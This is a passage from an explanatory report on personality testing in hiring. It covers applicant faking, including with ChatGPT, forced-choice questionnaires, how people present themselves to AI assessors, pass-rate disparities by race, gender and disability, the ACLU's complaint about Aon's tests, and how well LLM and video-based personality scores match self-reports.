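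On this account, a faked conscientiousness score partly measures intelligence, though poorly. It can therefore still help predict performance, even though it measures conscientiousness less well. But an employer that already gives applicants an ability test would learn less from the score than its correlation with performance suggests. Watrin and colleagues cite recent evidence that conscientiousness scores and ability are more closely correlated when people fake. They looked for studies that measured both in real applicants and then tracked the applicants' performance, and found none.

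### Forced-choice questionnaires

An ordinary questionnaire asks people to rate each statement separately, so an applicant can agree with every flattering one. A forced-choice questionnaire asks people to pick which of two or more statements describes them best, and the statements sound about equally good, so there is no obviously right answer.

The forced-choice format can make it hard to compare people. If each question asks people to rank five statements, one for each trait, and awards from five points for the first down to one for the last, everyone collects 15 points per question. Someone who is unusually conscientious, agreeable and calm gets the same total as someone who is none of these things, and the scores show only which of their own traits are strongest. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Quasi-ipsative tests loosen the rule so that totals can differ between people. Across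 49 samples that had taken both formats, *It's All Relative* found that how much forced-choice scores depend on one another varies considerably.

The meta-analysis *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* reports that forced-choice scores rise by only 0.06 standard deviations overall when the stakes are high. That figure may understate faking, because when a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another, the average over all traits can hardly change, however much people fake. Martínez and Salgado looked at conscientiousness separately and found inflation of 0.49 standard deviations on quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 on ipsative ones, where an applicant can put the conscientious statement first every time. The inflation was smaller among real applicants than in experiments.

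Even so, a well-built forced-choice test is probably the best available defence. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* cites earlier meta-analyses as evidence that properly designed forced-choice tests resist faking much better than ordinary questionnaires and predict work outcomes better. Loy and colleagues also recommend the format, but Watrin and colleagues left it out of their analysis because of the difficulty of comparing people's scores.

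Employers can also warn applicants against faking. Hogrefe cites a meta-analysis in which warnings had a moderate effect that varied greatly between studies, and cautions that threatening to detect faking may mislead applicants if the employer has no valid way to do so.

### Chatbots as test-takers

Applicants need much less skill to fake answers with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write it. They can paste in the job advertisement and the questions and ask for the ideal answers. Hogrefe describes two 2024 studies in which LLMs given job descriptions produced more desirable profiles than people, including students, whom researchers had told to fake. The models did worse on less familiar traits such as integrity, and forced-choice questions were harder for both people and models to fake.

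*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 100 working adults and 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the humans. The results were closer than in the earlier comparison, perhaps because working adults know better than students what an employer wants to hear.

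The researchers also tried two ways to catch fakers. An impression management scale is meant to detect claims that are too good to be true, such as never having stolen anything. In an overclaiming questionnaire, people mark which names or things they recognise from a list that includes some that do not exist. When the researchers coached ChatGPT about the detection methods, it claimed to recognise fewer invented items, and according to Hogrefe's account, its scores then no longer differed meaningfully from those of the human fakers.

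Neither method is reliable with people either. According to Hogrefe, impression management scores correlate with real conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so using them penalises some honest people for their good qualities. When researchers used these scores to correct personality scores, predictions generally did not improve and sometimes got worse. Hogrefe sells personality tests and a testing platform, which makes this admission more credible.

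Outside the laboratory, applicants' scores seem to have changed little since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large archives of real applicants' results from before and after the release on two cognitive tests and one personality test. They found statistically significant changes, but these were close to zero and went in both directions. They concluded that there was no meaningful sign of widespread cheating.

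The two findings are compatible. Applicants were already inflating their own scores, so if a chatbot fakes about as well as a person, using one changes little. Many applicants may also not use one. In the surveys that Hogrefe cites, 29% to 38% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI in recruitment tests, but not all of them will necessarily do so.

The average score can also stay nearly stable while the mix of top scorers changes. Suppose 5% of applicants use a chatbot and each gains one standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, but if the employer interviews the top 5% of scorers, about 23% of interviewees will be chatbot users. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at the highest scores as well as the mean. Models have improved a great deal since the ChatGPT experiments, so those results probably understate what applicants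 can do today.

### Whether machine scoring escapes the problem

Software that scores an interview does not ask applicants to rate themselves, so they cannot inflate their own ratings. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, found less self-flattery in a chatbot's trait scores than in questionnaires. But applicants can still change how they behave, and staff who know that software reads their messages may write more cautiously.

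Some applicants perform for the software. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) combined interviews with an analysis of Reddit posts about AI interviewers. Eighteen Reddit users and five interviewees reported exaggerating their energy or expressions, for instance with forced smiles or constant eye contact, because they assumed the system tracked these cues. Others used LLMs to write their answers, and one commenter described letting an AI voice deliver them. People who post about beating AI interviews are not typical applicants, so these reports don't show how common the tactics are.

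In 12 studies with 13,342 people, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will judge them. In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two identical jobs. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on average on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. The researchers could not randomly assign freelancers to the two jobs, but the effect also appeared in experiments with random assignment.

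One of these experiments tested whether the change would affect who gets selected. Participants described how they approach tasks on two occasions at least four days apart, and 1,138 people completed both. On the first occasion, those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking. The average was 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, so the increase was more than twice as large with an AI. Under a hypothetical rule that accepts only people who score above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

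The 27% is not a reliable forecast for real hiring. The participants were imagining an application, and the researchers invented the cut-off, though other cut-offs gave similar patterns. People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 27% would probably have crossed the cut-off even if the same assessor had assessed them both times.

Goergen and colleagues got a similar result when something real was at stake. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well they described them, and told each that either an algorithm or a person would use the rankings to decide who could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes can add up to between 10 (all at the top) and 26 (all at the bottom). The median sum was 16 for people who expected the algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person.

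This seems to happen because people believe AI values analysis over feeling. In a further experiment, people who first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong then ranked themselves much as they would have for a human. When participants had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed.

Analytical thinking is not one of the Big Five, so these results do not show how much a trait score would change. But people who expected an AI also described themselves as less creative, less attentive to ethical and social considerations and less willing to invest effort. These qualities are similar to openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Applicants may therefore lower their scores on traits an employer wants because they have guessed wrongly about the software.

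Applicants also engage in outright deception in video interviews. Across eight studies, *From Opacity to Transparency* found that people felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm evaluated their interview than when a human did. Telling them how the evaluation worked reduced both to nearly the levels seen with a human evaluator. According to *Interviewing with AI?*, the University of Georgia's account of the research, the informed group learned that the system would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate them on teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

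This fits the experiments on analytical self-presentation. People who know only that an AI will judge them try to guess what it rewards, and an explanation reduces that guessing. An explanation might still help someone determined to cheat. Software also doesn't always increase faking. Goergen and colleagues cite interview studies by Suen and Hung in which faking rose or fell depending on how the AI interviewer looked and how much it explained.

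*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports a system that detected applicants' deception from facial expressions and head movements much more accurately than human interviewers did. The researchers recruited 150 applicants at one Taiwanese company and its subsidiaries, 121 of whom gave complete data, and compared the system with 30 interviewers. That is a small sample for a claim about faces in general. Because the system had to be trained to spot lying, its accuracy is also weak evidence about the trait-scoring products that employers buy. In the University of Georgia's account, the AI favoured by industry scored applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications.

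Human evaluators who watched the videos without AI scores generally gave embellishers lower ratings. When they could see the AI scores, they anchored on them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores did not separate honest from deceptive applicants. A human reviewer who sees the AI score may therefore add little protection against faking. Promising applicants a human reviewer does not fully restore their normal behaviour either. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would do the first assessment and a human would make the final decision, people presented themselves as more analytical than they did for a human alone, though less so than for an AI alone.

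## Group differences in personality scores and hiring

A score that predicts performance on average can still put some groups of applicants at a disadvantage. People often confuse three questions about this: whether groups differ in their average scores, whether the same score means the same thing in each group, and whether the employer passes groups at different rates. A questionnaire can give misleading scores for a group whose average looks normal, and an employer can pass two groups at quite different rates even when their averages are close.

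### Average scores by race, gender and age

Researchers measure the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. At a gap of 0.16, a random person from the lower-scoring group would outscore one from the higher-scoring group about 45 times in 100. At 0.79, this would happen about 29 times in 100.

Sackett and colleagues compiled estimates of the differences between Black and white people's average scores. White people scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on tests of general mental ability, 0.16 higher on extraversion, 0.10 higher on openness, 0.09 higher on emotional stability and 0.03 higher on agreeableness. Black people scored 0.07 higher on conscientiousness. Some of the estimates come from people who were not applying for a job, so the gaps among applicants may be somewhat different.

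Gender gaps in personality scores depend heavily on the trait. *Gender Differences in Personality Traits Across Cultures* (Costa, Terracciano and McCrae, 2001) compared questionnaire scores from 26 cultures. Women scored higher on neuroticism and agreeableness and men on assertiveness, a part of extraversion, but the gaps were small compared with the variation among women and among men. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues) cites Lee and Ashton's finding of a large gap in emotionality, a trait in the HEXACO model that covers fearfulness, worry and attachment to others. Women scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than men on emotionality, 0.37 higher on honesty-humility and only 0.08 higher on extraversion. An employer who screened for low emotionality would therefore pass far fewer women than men, while one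 who screened for high honesty-humility, the trait most closely tied to misconduct, would pass fewer men.

Average personality scores also change with age. Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006) pooled 92 samples in *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* and found that people become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. A 22-year-old who narrowly fails a cut-off on conscientiousness might well pass it ten years later.

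### How a cut-off turns a gap into unequal pass rates

If scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and an employer sets a cut-off that 20% of the higher-scoring group pass, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's average. If the other group's average is 0.16 standard deviations lower, the cut-off is 1.00 standard deviations above it, and about 16% of that group pass. The ratio of the two pass rates, calculated before rounding, is 0.79.

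US agencies have long used a rule of thumb from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.79 is just below that threshold. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection behind the guideline. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

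The table applies the same calculation to the gaps between Black and white people.

| Method | Gap in standard deviations | Lower-scoring group's pass rate when 20% of the other group pass | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | 19% | 0.96 |
| Conscientiousness (Black people score higher) | 0.07 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 18% | 0.88 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 17% | 0.87 |
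| Extraversion | 0.16 | 16% | 0.79 |
| Structured interviews | 0.23 | 14% | 0.71 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.32 | 12% | 0.61 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.79 | 5% | 0.26 |

A stricter cut-off lowers the ratio of the lower-scoring group's pass rate to the higher-scoring group's. With a gap of 0.16 standard deviations, the ratio is 0.94 if 80% of the higher-scoring group pass, 0.87 if half pass and 0.71 if only 5% pass. The test publisher Hogrefe advises using personality tests only to reject the lowest scorers, because of faking. Following this advice therefore also limits adverse impact.

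Two groups with the same average score can pass at different rates. If the standard deviation of scores is 10% smaller in one group than in the other, and 5% of the more varied group pass, only about 3.4% of the less varied group will, a pass-rate ratio of 0.68.

A single employer often can't tell whether it has a problem. With 100 applicants in each group and a true gap of 0.16 standard deviations, it should expect to pass 20 people from one group and 16 from the other, but chance alone typically moves that difference by about five people in either direction.

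Adding a personality test to a mental ability test leaves much of the score gap between white and Black applicants. If an employer averaged a mental ability score and a conscientiousness score, and the two were unrelated, the gap would shrink from 0.79 to 0.51 standard deviations. If 20% of white applicants then passed, about 9% of Black applicants would.

Dropping the ability test works better. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) examined combinations of six hiring methods and found that leaving out mental ability tests generally lowers validity little, if at all, while substantially reducing adverse impact. Reaching an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 still lowers validity somewhat, though less than researchers used to think. The table suggests this is because even structured interviews, the best single predictor, fall below 0.80 at this cut-off.

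### Whether a score means the same thing in each group

Researchers can check whether a score predicts job performance equally well for two groups by plotting performance against the score separately for each. If one group's line lies above the other's, people in that group work better than their scores suggest, and using the same cut-off for both groups underrates them. The check needs performance data on many people from both groups, which few employers have. Any bias in supervisors' ratings of performance also affects the result.

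Another check is whether people with the same level of a trait answer each question in much the same way, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, the question is measuring something besides the trait.

Self-reported personality scores can mislead when compared across countries. People rating how organised they are presumably compare themselves with those around them, and those standards vary between countries. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, compared national averages for conscientiousness with signs of it in everyday life, such as the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal clerks. These signs agreed with countries' reputations for conscientiousness but not with people's ratings of themselves or their peers. An employer who ranks applicants from several countries on one scale may partly be ranking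 their standards of comparison.

A small gap between two groups' average scores does not show that a test is fair. Questions that favour one group can offset questions that favour the other, leaving the averages close even though the test misjudges many individuals. Comparing averages can also hide unfairness to smaller groups. Autistic applicants, for example, are included in both the Black and white averages, so the gap between the two does not show how the test treats them.

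### Autistic applicants and applicants with mental health conditions

Some personality traits overlap with the signs clinicians use to diagnose a condition. Questionnaires measure neuroticism by asking about low mood and worry, which are also symptoms of depression and anxiety. Autism involves differences in social communication and often a strong preference for routine, so an autistic person may honestly disagree with statements about enjoying parties, reading faces or liking change. Those answers lower their extraversion and openness scores.

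Gaps in personality scores between people with and without a mental disorder can be far larger than those between racial groups. *Linking "Big" Personality Traits to Anxiety, Depressive, and Substance Use Disorders* (Kotov, Gamez and colleagues, 2010) pooled studies of people with and without these disorders and found that those with a disorder scored on average 1.65 standard deviations higher on neuroticism and 1.01 lower on conscientiousness. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lodi-Smith and colleagues found that autism is associated with higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four Big Five traits.

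If an employer set a cut-off on emotional stability that 20% of people without a disorder passed, fewer than 1% of people with a disorder would pass, given the gap of 1.65 standard deviations. The expected gap in job performance is much smaller. At the average validity of 0.09 for general questionnaires, it is 0.09 × 1.65, or about 0.15 standard deviations. On that estimate, 44% of people with a disorder would outperform the median person without one, yet the employer would reject nearly all of them.

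The figures for real applicants are probably less extreme. Many participants in such studies were patients, some severely ill, and people may not apply for jobs during a severe episode. Applicants can also hide a condition by faking, as others hide low conscientiousness. Neither meta-analysis followed applicants through a hiring process, so they show a risk of exclusion but not its size.

A low score can harm an applicant even if it is accurate. Someone who avoids large groups may be an excellent bookkeeper, so screening them out can hurt the employer too. The score can also be wrong. If an applicant fills in the questionnaire during a depressive episode, their answers describe that episode, which may pass, but the employer reads them as a lasting trait.

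Tests of emotional skill raise the same concern. In October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a test called Emotify. The test asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions, which the ACLU says closely mirrors the clinical tests used to diagnose autism. Big Issue's *Government urged to stop using 'personality tests' in its hiring process* reports that autism charities in Britain have urged the government to stop using the Civil Service's judgement test, and that they describe such tests as one of the biggest barriers for autistic people.

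### The complaint over Aon's tests

The most detailed public case concerns Aon, a professional services company that says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) is mainly about ADEPT-15, a personality test with 15 scales, ten of which derive from the Big Five.

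ADEPT-15 is a forced-choice test made up of pairs of statements. Applicants pick one statement from each pair and mark how strongly they agree with it. They can't skip a pair or reject both statements. Software chooses each pair based on their earlier answers.

The ACLU compared statements from the test with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. Its client remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." One of the questionnaires contains nearly the same statement in reverse, about finding it easy to tell what someone feels from their face. Aon's public demonstration of the test also includes a statement about doing better when things are consistent and predictable, and the questionnaires include items on how people react to changes in routine.

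Aon advertised ADEPT-15 as designed for minimal differences by disability. In 166 pages of technical documentation, the ACLU found one step towards that goal, a review of the test's statements by outside lawyers. The examples of their changes involved words such as "seeing" and "hearing". The documentation mentions no review by specialists in autism or mental health.

The test also has low reliability, which affects every applicant. When people took it twice, two weeks apart, ten of the 15 scales had a reliability below 0.70, the minimum that Aon itself recommends to buyers of such tests. The scale for awareness of other people's feelings had a reliability of 0.44, which means that someone whose true score is exactly average would score between the 7th and 93rd percentiles 95% of the time.

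An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that the company designs its assessments to follow industry best practice and legal and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Aon has also described a case in its marketing in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This evidence is relevant, but it covers only people who disclosed a disability to an employer, and it groups together conditions as different as deafness and depression. The ACLU gave no pass rates for autistic applicants on ADEPT-15, so its evidence makes exclusion likely but doesn't show how often it happens.

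The racial gaps in the case concern a different product, gridChallenge, a game that tests mental ability. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), Aon's own study of the game found that all non-white groups scored lower on average than white test-takers. The gap was largest for Black test-takers, at about 0.5 standard deviations in a sample of 350. By the calculation above, about 9% of Black applicants would pass a cut-off that 20% of white applicants pass.

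An applicant whose details match those of the ACLU's client filed a discrimination charge with the EEOC in November 2023. The agency dismissed the charge, which does not settle whether discrimination took place, and issued a notice allowing him to sue. In December 2025 he brought a class action in federal court in Illinois against Aon and MarketStar, the sales company that had rejected him. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits, and the FTC does not appear to have acted on the ACLU's request.

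The lawsuit has weak points. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar automatically rejects low scorers, often before anyone reads their application, yet the applicant had interviews with a recruiter, a sales director and two sales engineers. It also invokes the four-fifths guideline because the average score of Black test-takers was less than four-fifths of the highest group's average. But the guideline compares pass rates, and a ratio of average scores means little because Aon could change it by adding 100 points to everyone's score.

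### Bias in machine scoring

Software that scores interviews usually transcribes speech first, and the transcription is less accurate for some speakers than for others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

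Transcription has improved greatly since then, but newer systems make a different kind of error. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that OpenAI's transcription software Whisper invented phrases in its transcripts of about 1% of recordings. It did so somewhat more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. More than a third of the invented phrases contained something harmful, such as a reference to violence. If a trait score or conflict flag were based on such a transcript, the speaker would be judged on words the software invented.

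Even with an accurate transcript, a model may judge people by their dialect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked what the writers were like and which jobs would suit them. The models described the writers of African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs. When asked directly about Black people, however, the models gave much more positive answers. A vendor that checks for bias only by changing applicants' names or stated race could miss this effect.

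To test personality scoring itself, Zhang and colleagues asked 685 people to apply for a fictitious management traineeship by answering eight questions on video. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rated each person's extraversion and conscientiousness from the transcripts. The researchers compared these ratings with people's own questionnaire scores, the ratings of trained observers who had watched the videos, and the ratings of a smaller model they had trained on their own data.

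Women scored higher than men on both traits by every method. The table shows the gaps and the share of men who would pass a cut-off that 20% of women pass.

| Source of the score | Extraversion gap | Men who pass | Conscientiousness gap | Men who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own questionnaire | 0.10 | 17% | 0.42 | 10% |
| Trained observers | 0.31 | 12% | 0.48 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 11% | 0.31 | 13% |
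| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 12% | 0.40 | 11% |
| Model trained on the data | 0.44 | 10% | 0.68 | 6% |

For extraversion, the gender gap in both the software's and the observers' ratings was at least three times the gap in self-reports. Women may have come across as more outgoing in the interview than they consider themselves, or the observers and the models may give higher scores to a manner of speaking more common among women. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no record of how anyone behaved at work.

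Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 did not significantly increase the gender gap compared with self-reports, but this is only weakly reassuring. GPT-4's gap for extraversion was the same size as the observers' gap, which was significantly larger than the gap in self-reports. When an employer ranks applicants, the size of the gap affects who passes, whether or not it is statistically significant.

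The smaller model had the largest gaps, perhaps largely because it gave most people similar scores. Its gender gap for conscientiousness was slightly narrower than the observers' in rating points, but larger relative to the spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.26 points against the observers' 0.42. When an employer picks the top scorers from such a narrow range, a small difference between groups excludes many people from the lower-scoring group.

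The observers' ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.25 with how attractive other raters found the applicant, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for GPT-4, which saw only text. The correlations for the language models were about the same as for people's own questionnaires. Age made almost no difference to any of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not test for differences by race, accent or disability.

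Employers today use much newer models, and the direction of bias can change from one model or prompt to the next. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to decide from résumés which applicants to interview. When the instructions were simple, adding a warning against discrimination removed most bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. An employer therefore has to check pass rates with its own instructions and cut-off, and recheck them whenever the vendor changes the model.

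## How closely machine scores match questionnaires and human raters

Pass rates show whom a machine score favours, but not whether it reflects personality. Researchers test whether it does by measuring convergent validity. They use software to score people's text, speech or video, then correlate those scores with the same people's questionnaire answers or, sometimes, with observers' ratings.

The software may be a large language model that gets only an instruction, such as to rate the speaker's extraversion from 1 to 5. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring. They can also fine-tune the model first by training it further on data from people whose trait scores they already know. They then have to test it on other people, because a model can memorise the scores of the people in its training data.

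### The human yardstick

No machine score will match a questionnaire perfectly, so researchers usually compare its accuracy with how well ratings by people who know someone match that person's own. In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) reported a correlation of 0.49 between Facebook users' self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them. For work colleagues, they cited a correlation of 0.27 from an earlier meta-analysis.

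Both figures are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. If each questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, the uncorrected correlations would be about 0.39 for friends and 0.22 for colleagues. Most studies of machine scores report uncorrected correlations, so these lower numbers are the fairer comparison. What "as accurate as a human" means therefore depends on how well the human knows the person.

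### Good results from thoughts, diaries and conversations

Some of the best results for zero-shot scoring come from people talking freely about their lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial LLMs score the Big Five from people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as acquaintances' ratings usually do, or better. Results differed between models, and the average of all seven agreed best with the self-reports, presumably because averaging cancels out some of each model's errors.

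The University of Michigan's summary of this research, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports that the study had more than 160 participants and that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. But no friends or relatives rated these participants, so the comparison relies on figures from other studies.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used the same diaries to score signs of mental illness. For two to three weeks, 108 people spent about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event. On average, each person recorded 15 diaries, totaling roughly 1,800 words. Six LLMs rated every diary, and the researchers averaged the ratings. People with higher scores reported more symptoms, with an average correlation of 0.42 across five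 kinds of problem. The scores matched day-to-day changes within a person less closely, with a correlation of 0.28.

A correlation of 0.42 is about what one would expect from a friend's ratings, but the conditions were favourable. The instructions asked people to describe how they had behaved and felt, which is what a rater would want to know, and nobody was competing for a job. The researchers also balanced the sample between people with and without a history of mental health treatment, so symptoms probably varied more than they would among applicants. If scores varied 20% less among applicants, the correlation would fall to about 0.35.

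Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring written answers. All showed some validity, with fine-tuned models doing best and zero-shot models worst. Questions written to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones because people's answers contained more information about that trait.

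Chawota and colleagues also trained models on human ratings of the answers instead of on the writers' questionnaires. The models' scores then correlated with the ratings at 0.83 on average. Software can therefore largely replace a human who reads and rates such answers, though that human could still be wrong about the writer.

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions when an answer is too vague. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with an LLM, four for each trait. To assess neuroticism, for instance, it asked about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. Correlations between the resulting scores and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

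Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they never saw a stranger's profile, which they might have rated just as highly.

### Weak results from interviews, posts and résumés

The same kind of software did much worse on interviews about stressful experiences. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 518 such interviews from earlier studies, all with complete questionnaires. They gave the transcripts to four LLMs without further training. The highest correlation with the questionnaires was 0.27, for a single item about being lazy. The best result for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. With a correlation of 0.25, about 58 of every 100 people whom the software puts in the upper half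 also put themselves there in their questionnaire answers.

One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model scored this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the person's own answers gave a score of 2.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model took one busy week as evidence of a lasting trait. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not reliably help.

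Longer transcripts raised the correlations only up to a point. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they reached about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words, did no better in that test.

Facebook posts cover a much longer period than one interview. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score two years of posts by 1,214 Italian users, most of them under 26. Each model scored every user ten times per year of posts. Even the average of all these scores correlated only weakly to moderately with self-reports, from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

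The two models agreed far more closely with each other, at 0.58 to 0.83. They evidently drew similar conclusions from the same posts, but those conclusions did not match what users said about themselves. Agreement between two AI products therefore does not show an employer that either is accurate.

Résumés produced the worst results. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, collected résumés and 30-item personality questionnaires from 72 students at a US university. Three small open models classified each student as high or low on each trait. The correct answer was "high" for anyone above the group's median. The models were right between 44% and 63% of the time, while random guessing would average 50%.

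Koizumi and colleagues also report that the models agreed with one another no better than chance, and slightly worse for most traits. On agreeableness, though, all three models gave the same answer for at least 66 of the 72 students, since one rated every student high and the other two rated 68 and 70 of them high. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected if the models assigned "high" and "low" labels at random in the same overall proportions. Models that rate nearly everyone high would agree almost as often by chance, so kappa is close to zero.

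The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The median student scored 4.00 out of 5 on agreeableness, so someone with 3.9 counted as "low", but the models weren't given this cutoff. The instructions also required an answer even if the evidence was incomplete. But an employer comparing applicants has the same problem, because résumés present nearly everyone as competent and cooperative, and giving them all the same label doesn't help the employer choose.

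### What fine-tuning adds

Zhu's team later trained models on their interviews, but at first this barely helped. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), every correlation stayed below 0.26, with or without fine-tuning.

A later paper by the same team, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), reports much better results. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same data with the same settings. The better run reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Extraversion came out at 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, while openness was slightly negative in both. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, reached at most 0.16 on any trait without fine-tuning.

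The 0.72 would be remarkable if it held up. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its reliability for conscientiousness was 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises 0.72 to 0.86, far above the 0.49 for friends, even though the software analyzed only about 15 minutes of speech.

There is reason to doubt these results because the researchers split the data only once, training on 80% of the people and testing on the other 20%, about 104 people. A simpler method, which turns each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a formula to them, gave less than 0.26 for every trait in the earlier paper but 0.48 for conscientiousness in the later one, using the same text-encoding software. The choice of people in the test group may explain part of that gap.

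The interviews also came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each study asked its own questions, so the text shows which group a person belongs to. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model can do well by learning those averages. If a quarter of the variation in scores were between groups, a model that gave everyone their group's average would reach a correlation of 0.50 without distinguishing between people in the same group.

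The published results combine all five groups, so they do not rule out this explanation. The simpler method also did better on conscientiousness after training on 82 people than on all 414, which might happen if it had picked up something easy to learn. Zhu and colleagues' explanation for that result is that they had kept one setting of the method fixed. An employer's applicants for one job form a single group, so knowing the group would not help a method score them.

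### Video interviews and the choice of label

Work on video interviews predates today's LLMs. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, recorded mock interviews with 1,073 students and online workers in three samples. Their software measured what people said, how their voices sounded, and how their faces and heads moved. They trained one set of models on people's self-reports and another on ratings by interviewers who watched the videos.

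The models trained on self-reports showed little evidence of reliability or validity. Those trained on interviewers' ratings did better, and their scores still agreed with interviewers' ratings in a sample that had answered different questions. Evidence was mixed on whether these models would give the same person a similar score in a second interview.

One likely reason is that the software and the interviewer see the same thing. Hickman and colleagues point out that observers cannot see a person's thoughts and feelings but do notice facial expressions that the person cannot see. Self-reports may therefore be better for measuring emotional stability and openness, and observers' ratings for visible traits such as extraversion. People also overrate themselves on clearly desirable traits, such as conscientiousness.

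All the earlier video studies that Hickman and colleagues reviewed trained and tested their models on observers' ratings, so high agreement may mean only that the software reproduced first impressions. The largest study used 10,000 clips from YouTube videos, each 15 seconds long, which is too little time to learn much about a stranger's conscientiousness.

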